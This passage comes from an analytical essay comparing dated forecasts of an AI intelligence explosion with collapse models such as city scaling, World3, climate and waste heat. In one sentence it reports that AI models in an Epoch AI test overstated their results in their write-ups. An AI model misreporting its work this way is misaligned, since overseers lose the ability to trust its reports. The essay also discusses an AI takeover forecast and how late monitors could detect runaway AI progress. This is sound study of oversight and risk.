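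Kurzweil knew that hardware alone wasn't enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. But he never worked out how long the reverse-engineering would take, so AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Today's leading systems were built with little help from brain scans.

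His two dates put 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, about eleven times Chan and colleagues' 17 months. The main reason is that his calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. The year 2045 is when a hardware trend crosses a level he chose, so it doesn't depend on when full automation arrives or how fast the feedback is.

### What current forecasters are dating

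The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It defines a series of milestones, partly by the choices a leading AI company would make. With an *Automated Coder*, the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

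In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that near-full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This second forecast depends on the acceleration being very short as well as on automation.

Other people revised their dates in the same month. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

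| Forecaster | Event | Date | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | First superhuman mind | 2005–2030 | Automation |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Hardware and brain research |
| Kurzweil | A year's new computers match a billion times all human brains | 2045 | Hardware trend |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Automation |
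| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automation and acceleration |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Unclear without a definition |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Automation and acceleration |
| Christiano | Possible AI takeover | Within 6–12 months of November 2026 | Rapid progress and a loss of control |

Christiano's date is for a catastrophe and Patel's is for a different event, so the two don't conflict, even though they are years apart. "Superhuman AI" could mean a system that beats people at AI research or one that beats them at everything, and one could arrive years before the other.

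### How the 2027 forecast was made

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. A straight-line extrapolation of AI systems' *research taste*, roughly their skill at choosing what to try next, gives July or September 2027. AI staff also reported how much the systems help them, and an exponential extrapolation of those reports gives mid-2028.

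METR's assessment of Anthropic had the biggest influence on the forecast. METR's central estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 2^0.8). But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

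The date shifts by more than a decade across that range. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed extrapolating the speed-up that AI gives programmers after subtracting 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. We can do the same for the overall pace of research. The November forecast also uses an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, so the part above 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, research would reach ten times its pace without AI in November 2027. Converting the top of METR's range in the same way gives a current speed-up of 2.4 and a tenfold pace by May 2027, while the bottom gives 1.23 and a tenfold pace only in 2038. This calculation is cruder than the group's own and treats the figure for May as exact, but it uses the same evidence.

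There is a particular reason to distrust the February 2027 date, which comes from the group's full simulation. Even the group's most aggressive version of the model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept the model as it was and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs are its oddest ones and may be a poor guide to the future. The forecasters suspect the model is wrong somewhere but couldn't establish where. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

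The group's dates have moved a lot within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, the whole group thought 2027 likely. Dates that move by a year or more between updates can't be exact to within a few months, even though forecasters should revise them when the evidence changes.

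*AI 2027* described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Slowing the whole scenario to that pace puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, so it would start later and take about a year and a half instead of one. By July, their preliminary figure had risen to 75%. In November, they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario.

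Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. This is some reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because none of the predictions covered what happens after AI systems take over AI research.

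### Automation doesn't settle what follows

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of the evidence on automation but denies that it is strong evidence about the next step. People with long timelines often think that AI systems could automate AI research and then stall, because improving at other kinds of work requires data from outside the laboratory. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI may account for less than 80% of it.

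He is right that the two steps need separate evidence. But a fast first step still makes an early date for the second more likely, because the second can't finish before the first. Someone who now expects full automation two years sooner, and still expects superintelligence five years after that, should expect superintelligence two years sooner too.

AI researchers also agree more about how AI will come to automate their work than about what will happen afterwards. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of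 the research. Their predictions diverged about what happens once AI systems become autonomous developers. They also disagreed about dates, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

The interviews therefore don't provide a consensus date. They aren't a poll, since 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and ten of those who did came through recommendations or professional contacts. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that leads to exponential growth. A researcher could expect such a process without expecting a finite-time singularity.

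### How much AI research AI systems can do

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress towards automation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced them in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had added harder tasks with checkable answers, and the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

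If that rate continues, the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours in September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about thirteen months later. No one knows which of these corresponds to full automation. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even for an Automated Coder, so they looked for other measures. Time horizons can also mislead because they become infinite if a system merely stops making mistakes.

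Anthropic's figures measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the company's graph of automation levels and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

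The date depends on the choice of curve. If we take the February figure as 1%, a straight line through the two data points has Claude leading all the work by February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points has it leading 99% by June 2027. Even then, people might still supervise all the work, and the last 1% might be the hardest.

Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for each human workday in its research organisation. The figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents do, and OpenAI noted that computing power had grown at the same time and that people still had to steer the work.

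Two studies tested whether AI systems could do the less routine parts of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

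In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and models have been improving fast. But the failures fit a broader pattern that Newsroom America notes: reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to use for tasks like choosing a new research direction. An AI system that does all the engineering can still speed up research a lot, but without good research judgement it isn't a Superhuman AI Researcher. The 2027 dates assume that this judgement will catch up within about a year.

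### Why the same growth can give many dates

If we knew the day of full automation and every number in the feedback equation, the equation would give an exact blow-up date, but only because it treats progress as perfectly smooth. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor and makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

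If h is the gain from one improvement, so that h = 1 means a doubling, the average wait for the next improvement shrinks by a factor of (1 + h)^(−ε) each time. The waits form a geometric series, which gives

average time to blow-up = average first wait / (1 − (1 + h)^(−ε))

If each improvement is a doubling, the first wait is 4.5 months and the growth exponent ε is 0.39, the waits add up to 19 months. The table shows results for improvements of different sizes, with their frequency adjusted to keep the average growth rate at the start the same.

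| Gain per improvement | Average first wait | Average time to blow-up | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically none |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

With 1% improvements, hundreds of short waits contribute to the total time, and unusually short and long ones largely cancel out. With tenfold improvements, the first wait alone makes up about 15 of the 25 months on average, so the explosion could come within months or take years, depending on how long that wait is. The average time to the explosion is also longer with tenfold improvements, because growth can't speed up until the next improvement arrives.

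Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast AI development. The size of an improvement is a free parameter that nobody has measured, and the model leaves out limits on chips and data. Real AI research has both small improvements and large ones, such as the transformer or the first reasoning models, and this mix makes the date harder to predict. Among all versions of the model with the same initial pace and the same average time to blow-up, the spread in blow-up times is smallest when improvements are all the same size.

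### Why waiting doesn't make the forecast sharper

As the singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in days and weeks but not in proportion to the time left. Each improvement shortens all the later waits by the same factor, so what remains is a smaller copy of the whole process and depends just as much on chance.

For improvements that double software quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When the average doubling time is 4.5 months, that range runs from about 10 to 32 months. When it has fallen to a month, the range narrows to about two to seven months, but the upper end is still more than three times the lower end.

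In this model, an improvement is no more likely tomorrow because it failed to arrive today. Each day without one therefore pushes the expected date a day later, until an improvement arrives and the date jumps earlier. Someone who published the model's forecast every week would seem to keep changing their mind, even if they had every parameter right.

Suppose governments need twelve months to put a response in place and want a 95% chance of finishing in time. By Li and colleagues' calculation for doublings, the governments would have to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the day of full automation, so the response would have to start before that day.

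Nobody knows the parameters, and this uncertainty greatly widens the range, though learning them could narrow it. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one published 90% range for the returns ratio r, from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, the condition for an explosion. If an explosion happens, the median wait after full automation is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Counting the cases with no explosion, the chance of one within five years of full automation is about 63%.

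The blow-up formula has ε in the denominator, so halving ε doubles the wait. If ε could be anywhere just above zero, the average wait is infinite, even among the cases that do explode, because the rare cases with tiny ε have extremely long waits. Someone who quotes an average date for the singularity has probably ruled out values of ε that close to zero, perhaps without noticing.

### How late the acceleration becomes visible

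Li and colleagues ask how many improvements a monitor must observe to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. To make the test as easy as possible, they assume the monitor sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating.

| Gain per improvement | Improvements needed | Average time needed | Time then left (5–95% range) |
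|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 2–19 days |

With doublings, the monitor can't be confident until research is already about ten times its starting speed. With tenfold jumps, the warning may come a couple of days before the blow-up.

Small improvements give more warning because many of them arrive early. If each improvement speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, the monitor needs about four times as many improvements to be sure, but they arrive about eight times as often, so it can be sure in about half the time. This is exact only in the limit of very small improvements, but it roughly describes the first two rows of the table.

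Real monitors have a harder job because they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues think this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they haven't proved it. Monitors also can't count improvements, so they must rely on papers, experiments and model releases, some of which turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Model releases may also become less useful, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

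A monitor inside a company might do better than the table suggests, because it can look at more than the timing of improvements. METR estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's internal evidence, without waiting for a long run of new models. But its range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to include both a modest gain from better tools and the beginning of much faster progress.

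## Growth that exhausts its resources or outruns adaptation

Growth can undermine itself before its blow-up date by using up something it depends on or by changing the world faster than people can adapt. The best-known equation that includes this danger comes from a study of cities.

### How output rises with the size of a city

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe. To each quantity they fitted

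Y = Y₀ × N^b

where N is a city's population, Y is its total of something, such as wages or roads, and Y₀ is a constant. The scaling exponent b is 1 if a city with twice as many people has exactly twice as much. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Quantity | b | Amount per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 12% more |
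| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | the same |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

People even walk faster in larger cities, by about 6% for each doubling of population.

Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that patents, wages and crime all depend on contacts between people. If a resident of the largest city has 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as a resident of the smallest settlement, which is one ten-millionth the size, the exponent b is between about 1.1 and 1.3, roughly the range they measured.

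To turn this into a theory of growth, they assume that a city spends its output on two things. Maintaining each resident costs M a year, and adding a new one costs C. Whatever remains after maintenance pays for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀N^b − MN) / C

Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, (Y₀N^(b−1) − M)/C. If b is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it only covers maintenance and growth stops. If b is 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1, a larger city has more left over per person, so it grows at a faster rate. When maintenance is small compared with output, this growth is hyperbolic, with growth exponent ε = b − 1, and the population reaches infinity in finite time.

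The same feedback can also make a city shrink. When b is above 1, a city has a break-even size at which its output covers maintenance. Below that size it shrinks, which lowers output per person and makes it shrink further. A shortage of resources can raise the break-even size above the size of even a large city. With b at 1.1, a 20% fall in Y₀ multiplies the break-even size by more than nine. A city of 5 million that had needed 1 million people to support itself would then need 9.3 million, and would start to decline.

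Real cities seem sturdier than this, since few have perished in modern times. Hiroshima and Nagasaki both recovered from atomic bombs.

The exponents were also measured by comparing different cities in the same year, but the equation describes one city over time. Large cities may have more patents per person partly because inventors move there. If all cities doubled in size, they couldn't all gain inventors from one another, so patents per person might rise by much less than 21%.

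### Whether each innovation must come sooner

Bettencourt and colleagues think a city can escape collapse by innovating. A major innovation changes the constants in the equation and starts a new cycle of growth with a later singularity. They estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years to make such an innovation. The time available is proportional to N^(1−b), where N is the population, so with b at 1.1 it falls to 40 years for a city of 10 million and 32 years for one of 100 million. They conclude that innovations must arrive faster and faster. Their evidence is New York, whose population grew in spurts between 1790 and 2004. The growth rate rose during each spurt, and later spurts were shorter.

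But the shrinking times don't by themselves support this conclusion. If a city of a million people has 50 years until the singularity, the same growth curve takes it to 10 million in about ten years, leaving 40 years with no innovation along the way. The rule only gives the time left before the original singularity.

An innovation has to slow growth to postpone the singularity, and how soon the next innovation must come depends on how much growth slows. The blow-up formula, 1/(ε × growth rate), gives the time left until the singularity. Suppose a city of 100,000 people grows by 2% a year, with ε at 0.1 and maintenance ignored. After 103 years it has a million people and is growing by 2.5% a year, with 397 years left. An innovation then cuts growth to 2.2% a year, which postpones the singularity by 57 years. In the table, an innovation comes after every tenfold increase in population and leaves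 growth 10% faster than the previous innovation did.

| Population at start of cycle | Growth rate at start | Time to singularity without another innovation | Time until the next innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 500 years | 103 years |
| 1 million | 2.20% | 455 years | 94 years |
| 10 million | 2.42% | 413 years | 85 years |

Each cycle is about 9% shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into roughly 1,130 years. As Sandberg points out, a city that survives through repeated innovation still grows super-exponentially on average and reaches a finite-time singularity. If every innovation instead brought growth back to 2%, each cycle would last 103 years and there would be no singularity. The claim that innovations must come ever faster therefore depends on growth restarting at a higher rate after each one. That may have been true of New York, but a few growth spurts in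 one city are weak evidence for a general law.

The estimate of 50 years is also shaky. It implies that a city of a million grows by about 15% a year. With the same costs and a more ordinary growth rate of 2%, the equation gives about 250 years. Replacing the exponent of 1.1 with the 1.27 measured for patents reduces the 50-year estimate to less than two years.

### From cities to civilisations

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the city equation to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet lets people anywhere interact as if they lived in one city, so the world's output and energy use would also rise faster than its population. The world would need major innovations at ever shorter intervals, until it needed the next one sooner than it could produce it. Wong and Bartlett call the resulting collapse, or retreat to a less active state,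 *asymptotic burnout*.

Shocks are more likely to cause burnout as the intervals between innovations shrink. If a war or an epidemic delays an innovation by ten years, the delay matters little to a civilisation with a century to spare, but if it has only eight years, the innovation comes too late. Growth also makes some shocks larger. Wong and Bartlett cite climate change, nuclear winter and misinformation that improves faster than people's ability to detect it.

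They argue that when b is between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to an infinite time, so a civilisation that never missed an innovation could last forever. Above 2, the total is finite. This threshold is correct only if the population grows by the same number of people in every cycle, which is an odd assumption for a model of accelerating growth. If the population doubles in every cycle, the total is finite for any b above 1. For example, if b is 1.2 and the first interval is 50 years, the intervals total about 386 years.

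Wong and Bartlett think that AI systems interacting mainly with one another could raise b and bring burnout closer. But such systems could also shorten the time it takes to innovate. Whether burnout happens depends on which falls faster, the time left before it or the time needed to innovate, and the city equation describes only one of these.

The alternative to burnout is a *homeostatic awakening*, in which a civilisation understands where its growth is leading early enough to change course, and puts stability first. Wong and Bartlett see small precedents in the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling and the cut in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. In each case, though, people curbed one harmful activity rather than growth itself. A successful awakening would prevent a singularity without causing a catastrophe.

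Wong and Bartlett offer their idea as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. They suggest that civilisations either burn out and disappear or awaken and stop expanding, but acknowledge that there is no evidence for this yet. The argument depends on the city equation being right and on the connected world behaving like a city, which nobody has measured. It also gives no date for a collapse. Their calculation that burnout would have taken between 1,000 and 10,000 years from the first cities assumes that collapse happens today.

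Sandberg groups the city model with the work of Didier Sornette under the name *complexity disaster*. As a society becomes more complex and interconnected, the benefits grow but so does the instability, until a crisis forces the society to work differently. In this sense, the singularity is the crisis, so neither can come before the other. The crisis need not be a catastrophe, because the change of regime that Johansen and Sornette expected could be a switch to slow, steady growth.

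Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Save 2050* that three crises may arrive in the same period: AI that escapes control, runaway growth of urban economies, and environmental tipping points. They reason that the three share causes, since better technology raises output, more output consumes more energy, and AI adds to all of this. They call it "plausible—though not established" that the AI and urban singularities could coincide. The paper mainly proposes a worldwide forecasting platform, and its date comes from the platform's horizon, not from an equation. The crises could also arrive at different times despite their shared causes, because AI research could speed up within months, while a power grid or an ice sheet takes years or centuries to respond.

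### Why a larger stock may not buy much time

None of these arguments identifies the resource that runs out. Suppose it is a mineral, and people have enough to last 200 years at today's rate of use. How long it lasts depends on how use grows. The table compares steady growth of 2% a year with hyperbolic growth that also starts at 2% a year but reaches infinity after 50 years.

| Growth of use | Supply at today's rate | Stock runs out after | Rate of use by then |
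|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 200 years | 80 years | 5 times today's |
| Exponential | 400 years | 110 years | 9 times |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 200 years | 49.1 years | 55 times |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 400 years | 49.98 years | about 2,980 times |

On the hyperbolic path, doubling the stock delays its exhaustion by only 11 months, but in those months use rises from 55 times today's level to nearly 3,000 times. If ε is 1 or less, reaching the singularity would require an infinite amount of the resource, so any finite stock runs out first, though a very large one could allow enormous growth before then.

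This arithmetic applies only if resource use rises in step with whatever is growing. But in the models of AI research with a fixed stock of chips, software can become hundreds of times as good while the chips draw about the same power. Running out of a mineral would stop this improvement only if it disrupted the supply of electricity or replacement chips.

Sandberg describes an older model by Rein Taagepera that combines population, technology and a nonrenewable resource. Population grows hyperbolically at first. If the resource runs short, the population levels off and then probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until another limit takes effect. It isn't possible to tell from the early growth curve which will happen.

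### The World3 model and its dates

In 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, links population, industrial capital, farming, nonrenewable resources and pollution. In the model, two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest. As resources become scarce, extracting them takes more capital, which leaves less for everything else. Population and industry in the model grow beyond what the planet can support, then decline.

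The team ran the model with different assumptions. These are the four runs that researchers have compared most closely with real data.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse caused by scarce resources |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse caused by pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast innovation | Some decline, because the technology is costly |
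| Stabilised world | Less industrial growth, more health care and education | No collapse |

"Collapse" here means that later generations are much worse off than earlier ones, which is a catastrophe even if humanity survives.

In the original business-as-usual run, according to the website Resilience, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Researchers have since checked whether the world is following this path. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes Gaya Herrington's comparison of a later version of World3 with data available in 2019. The second business-as-usual run and the comprehensive technology run matched the data most closely, and the stabilised world run matched least. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within two decades, but couldn't say whether a collapse or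 a milder decline would follow, because the two best-fitting runs hardly differ before 2020.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. They changed 35 of its parameters one at a time, kept whichever value brought the output closest to the data, and repeated this until the fit stopped improving. Their best-fitting version still collapses in the decade after 2023. Most of its peaks are higher than in the original run and come a few years later.

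The recalibration reduced the overall error by 18%. The error for industrial output fell by about 40%, but the error for human welfare doubled, and the fits for food and resources got slightly worse. With 35 adjustable parameters, some improvement was almost certain even if the model's structure is wrong.

A guest post from January 2026, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, adds vehicle production to Nebel and colleagues' chart. It places the industrial peak around the present and the start of population decline around 2030. Vehicle production is a poor proxy for all industry because it can fall for many reasons besides a shortage of resources.

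The main weakness of all these tests is that they check how well World3 reproduces growth, while people care about its forecast of collapse. As Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note, the assumptions about nonrenewable resources and lasting pollution are hard to check against available data. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for resource use and carbon dioxide as a proxy for pollution. A model can therefore match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about when, or whether, that growth ends, just as the early part of an S-curve is of little use for estimating its ceiling.

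### Substitution, efficiency and fewer births

Economists have objected to World3 since the 1970s. William Nordhaus called its method "measurements without data". Others argue that it underestimates human ingenuity, because when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it or find a substitute.

Nebel and colleagues reply that critics often treat one scenario as an exact prediction, and that the model includes several limits on growth. Doubling the model's resources removes the first shortage, but growth then continues until pollution causes a collapse. This is a fair answer to the claim that one substitute solves everything. It is less convincing against the argument about prices, because a society that can replace scarce metals may also be able to clean up its pollution. The comprehensive-technology run allows for that and avoids an outright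 collapse. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast people can innovate across many fields at once, and how much that costs.

*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) objects to the design of the scenarios, arguing that every path based on growth leads to collapse and only stabilisation avoids it. If so, collapse in these runs partly reflects the modellers' assumptions about growth. The comprehensive technology scenario is a partial exception because its declines are milder.

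The physicist Timothy Garrett doubts that efficiency can end an economy's need for energy. *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (Garrett, 2013) compares civilisation to a heat engine. Civilisation burns fuel to keep its networks running and uses any surplus to extend them. Larger networks reach more fuel, but the flow of energy rises only with the cube root of civilisation's material size. If accessible reserves stay the same, a civilisation eight times as large takes in only twice as much energy, or a quarter as much per unit of material. Growth then slows unless people find new reserves or need less energy to turn raw materials into useful things.

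Garrett concludes that a civilisation whose growth is near zero is fragile, because any additional decay of its networks makes it shrink. He thinks the danger is greatest after a period of rapid technological change, when worsening conditions could start an accelerating collapse. His conclusion doesn't include a date for such a collapse. It also relies on his earlier finding that accumulated wealth and energy use have a fixed relationship. That relationship may not last if people can create much more value with the same energy, as better software suggests they sometimes can.

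Forecasts of resource limits can be badly wrong when they leave out efficiency. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, predicted that the internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2063, which would prevent a singularity. The calculation starts with the internet using as much power as 30 nuclear plants, 2% of the world's electricity, and reaches 990 plants in 2045 and 1,500 around 2062, an increase of 30 plants a year. At that rate, the internet would have used about a quarter of the world's electricity by 2025. Enlit World (April 2026), in "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds", puts data centres' use in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours, less than 2% of the world's electricity. That figure leaves out the rest of the internet, but the forecast was clearly far too high.

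Falling birth rates also weaken the case for collapse. The city equation assumes that surplus output produces more people, and World3 has a similar feedback loop through births. The demographic transition broke that link, so world population can stop growing without a shortage. That makes a population singularity very unlikely and eases demand for food and land. Energy limits or pollution could still cause a collapse, because consumption per person can still rise. If surplus output went into building more AI workers, a similar link would return, but those workers would need electricity instead of food.

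### Climate and waste heat

*Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021) models a civilisation that burns fuel, which at first helps it grow and later harms it. The carbon dioxide level stands for technology and raises the birth rate, while warming raises the death rate in proportion to the square of the temperature change. The researchers started the model in 1820 and tuned it to match the Earth's population and temperature since then.

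In the model, 5°C of warming does enough harm to cancel the population's original growth rate. Because the planet's carrying capacity also limits growth, births and deaths at that temperature balance at half the population the planet could otherwise support. The model also includes planets with different orbits and atmospheres, and on many of them climate change cuts growth short. But its civilisations burn fuel for all their energy and never respond to the damage, so the model tests what happens if nobody acts and can't show how likely that is.

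Even clean energy ends up as heat. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam on how lasting exponential growth in energy use could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable through waste heat alone. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. At 2.3% annual growth, energy use rises tenfold each century. As a rough estimate, waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight after about two centuries, enough to warm the planet noticeably, and all of it after about four, by which time the Earth would be far too hot to live on.

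Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since they use energy that would reach the Earth anyway, but they can't supply more than the sunlight that falls on them. Moving industry into space would remove this limit on the Earth but leave others. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that if the economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. He expects growth to end in stagnation, an explosion or a collapse well before that.

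An explosion would bring the heat limit much closer. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, it would equal the incoming sunlight after 13 years. At today's growth rates, waste heat would build up far too slowly to prevent an explosion, but it could become a danger soon after one that spread from software to heavy industry.

### Which of these limits could come first

The answer depends on when the singularity would otherwise come. In the table, "singularity" means AI capable enough to transform the economy, and the last column assumes that such AI never arrives.

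| Mechanism | When it would take effect | Before a singularity by 2030? | Before one around 2050? | If there is no singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City growth that misses an innovation | About 50 years for a city of a million, or 250 at 2% growth | No | Unlikely | Possible if growth keeps accelerating |
| Asymptotic burnout | No date | No sign of it | Unknown | Possible if the world behaves like a city |
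| Complexity disaster | At the singularity itself | Neither is first | Neither is first | It doesn't happen either |
| World3 collapse | By the early 2030s | Too close to call | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, if the model is right |
| Garrett's accelerating collapse | No date | Unknown | Unknown | Possible if growth stalls |
| Unchecked climate change | No date in Savitch and colleagues' model | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
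| Waste heat | Two to four centuries | No | No | Yes, if energy use on Earth keeps growing |

World3 is the only one of these models that puts a decline close to the dates currently forecast for AI. Even if its date is right, a singularity could still come first. The fall in industrial output might begin gradually, and AI companies could keep running for years if they outbid other users for chips and electricity. The decline would have to cut off those supplies almost immediately to stop a singularity due in 2028, but it would have twenty years to stop one due in 2050.

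## Risk that builds up as technology advances

A resource shortage gets worse over years, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in any year. Such a danger has a *hazard rate* rather than a date. This is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

### From a yearly hazard to a total probability

At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the world gets through one year with a probability of about 0.99, through two years with 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. If the hazard changes over time, we add it up moment by moment to get the accumulated hazard H, and then

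probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

At a steady hazard rate of 1% a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.1 after ten years, 0.5 after fifty and 1 after a hundred. The corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are 9.5%, 39% and 63%.

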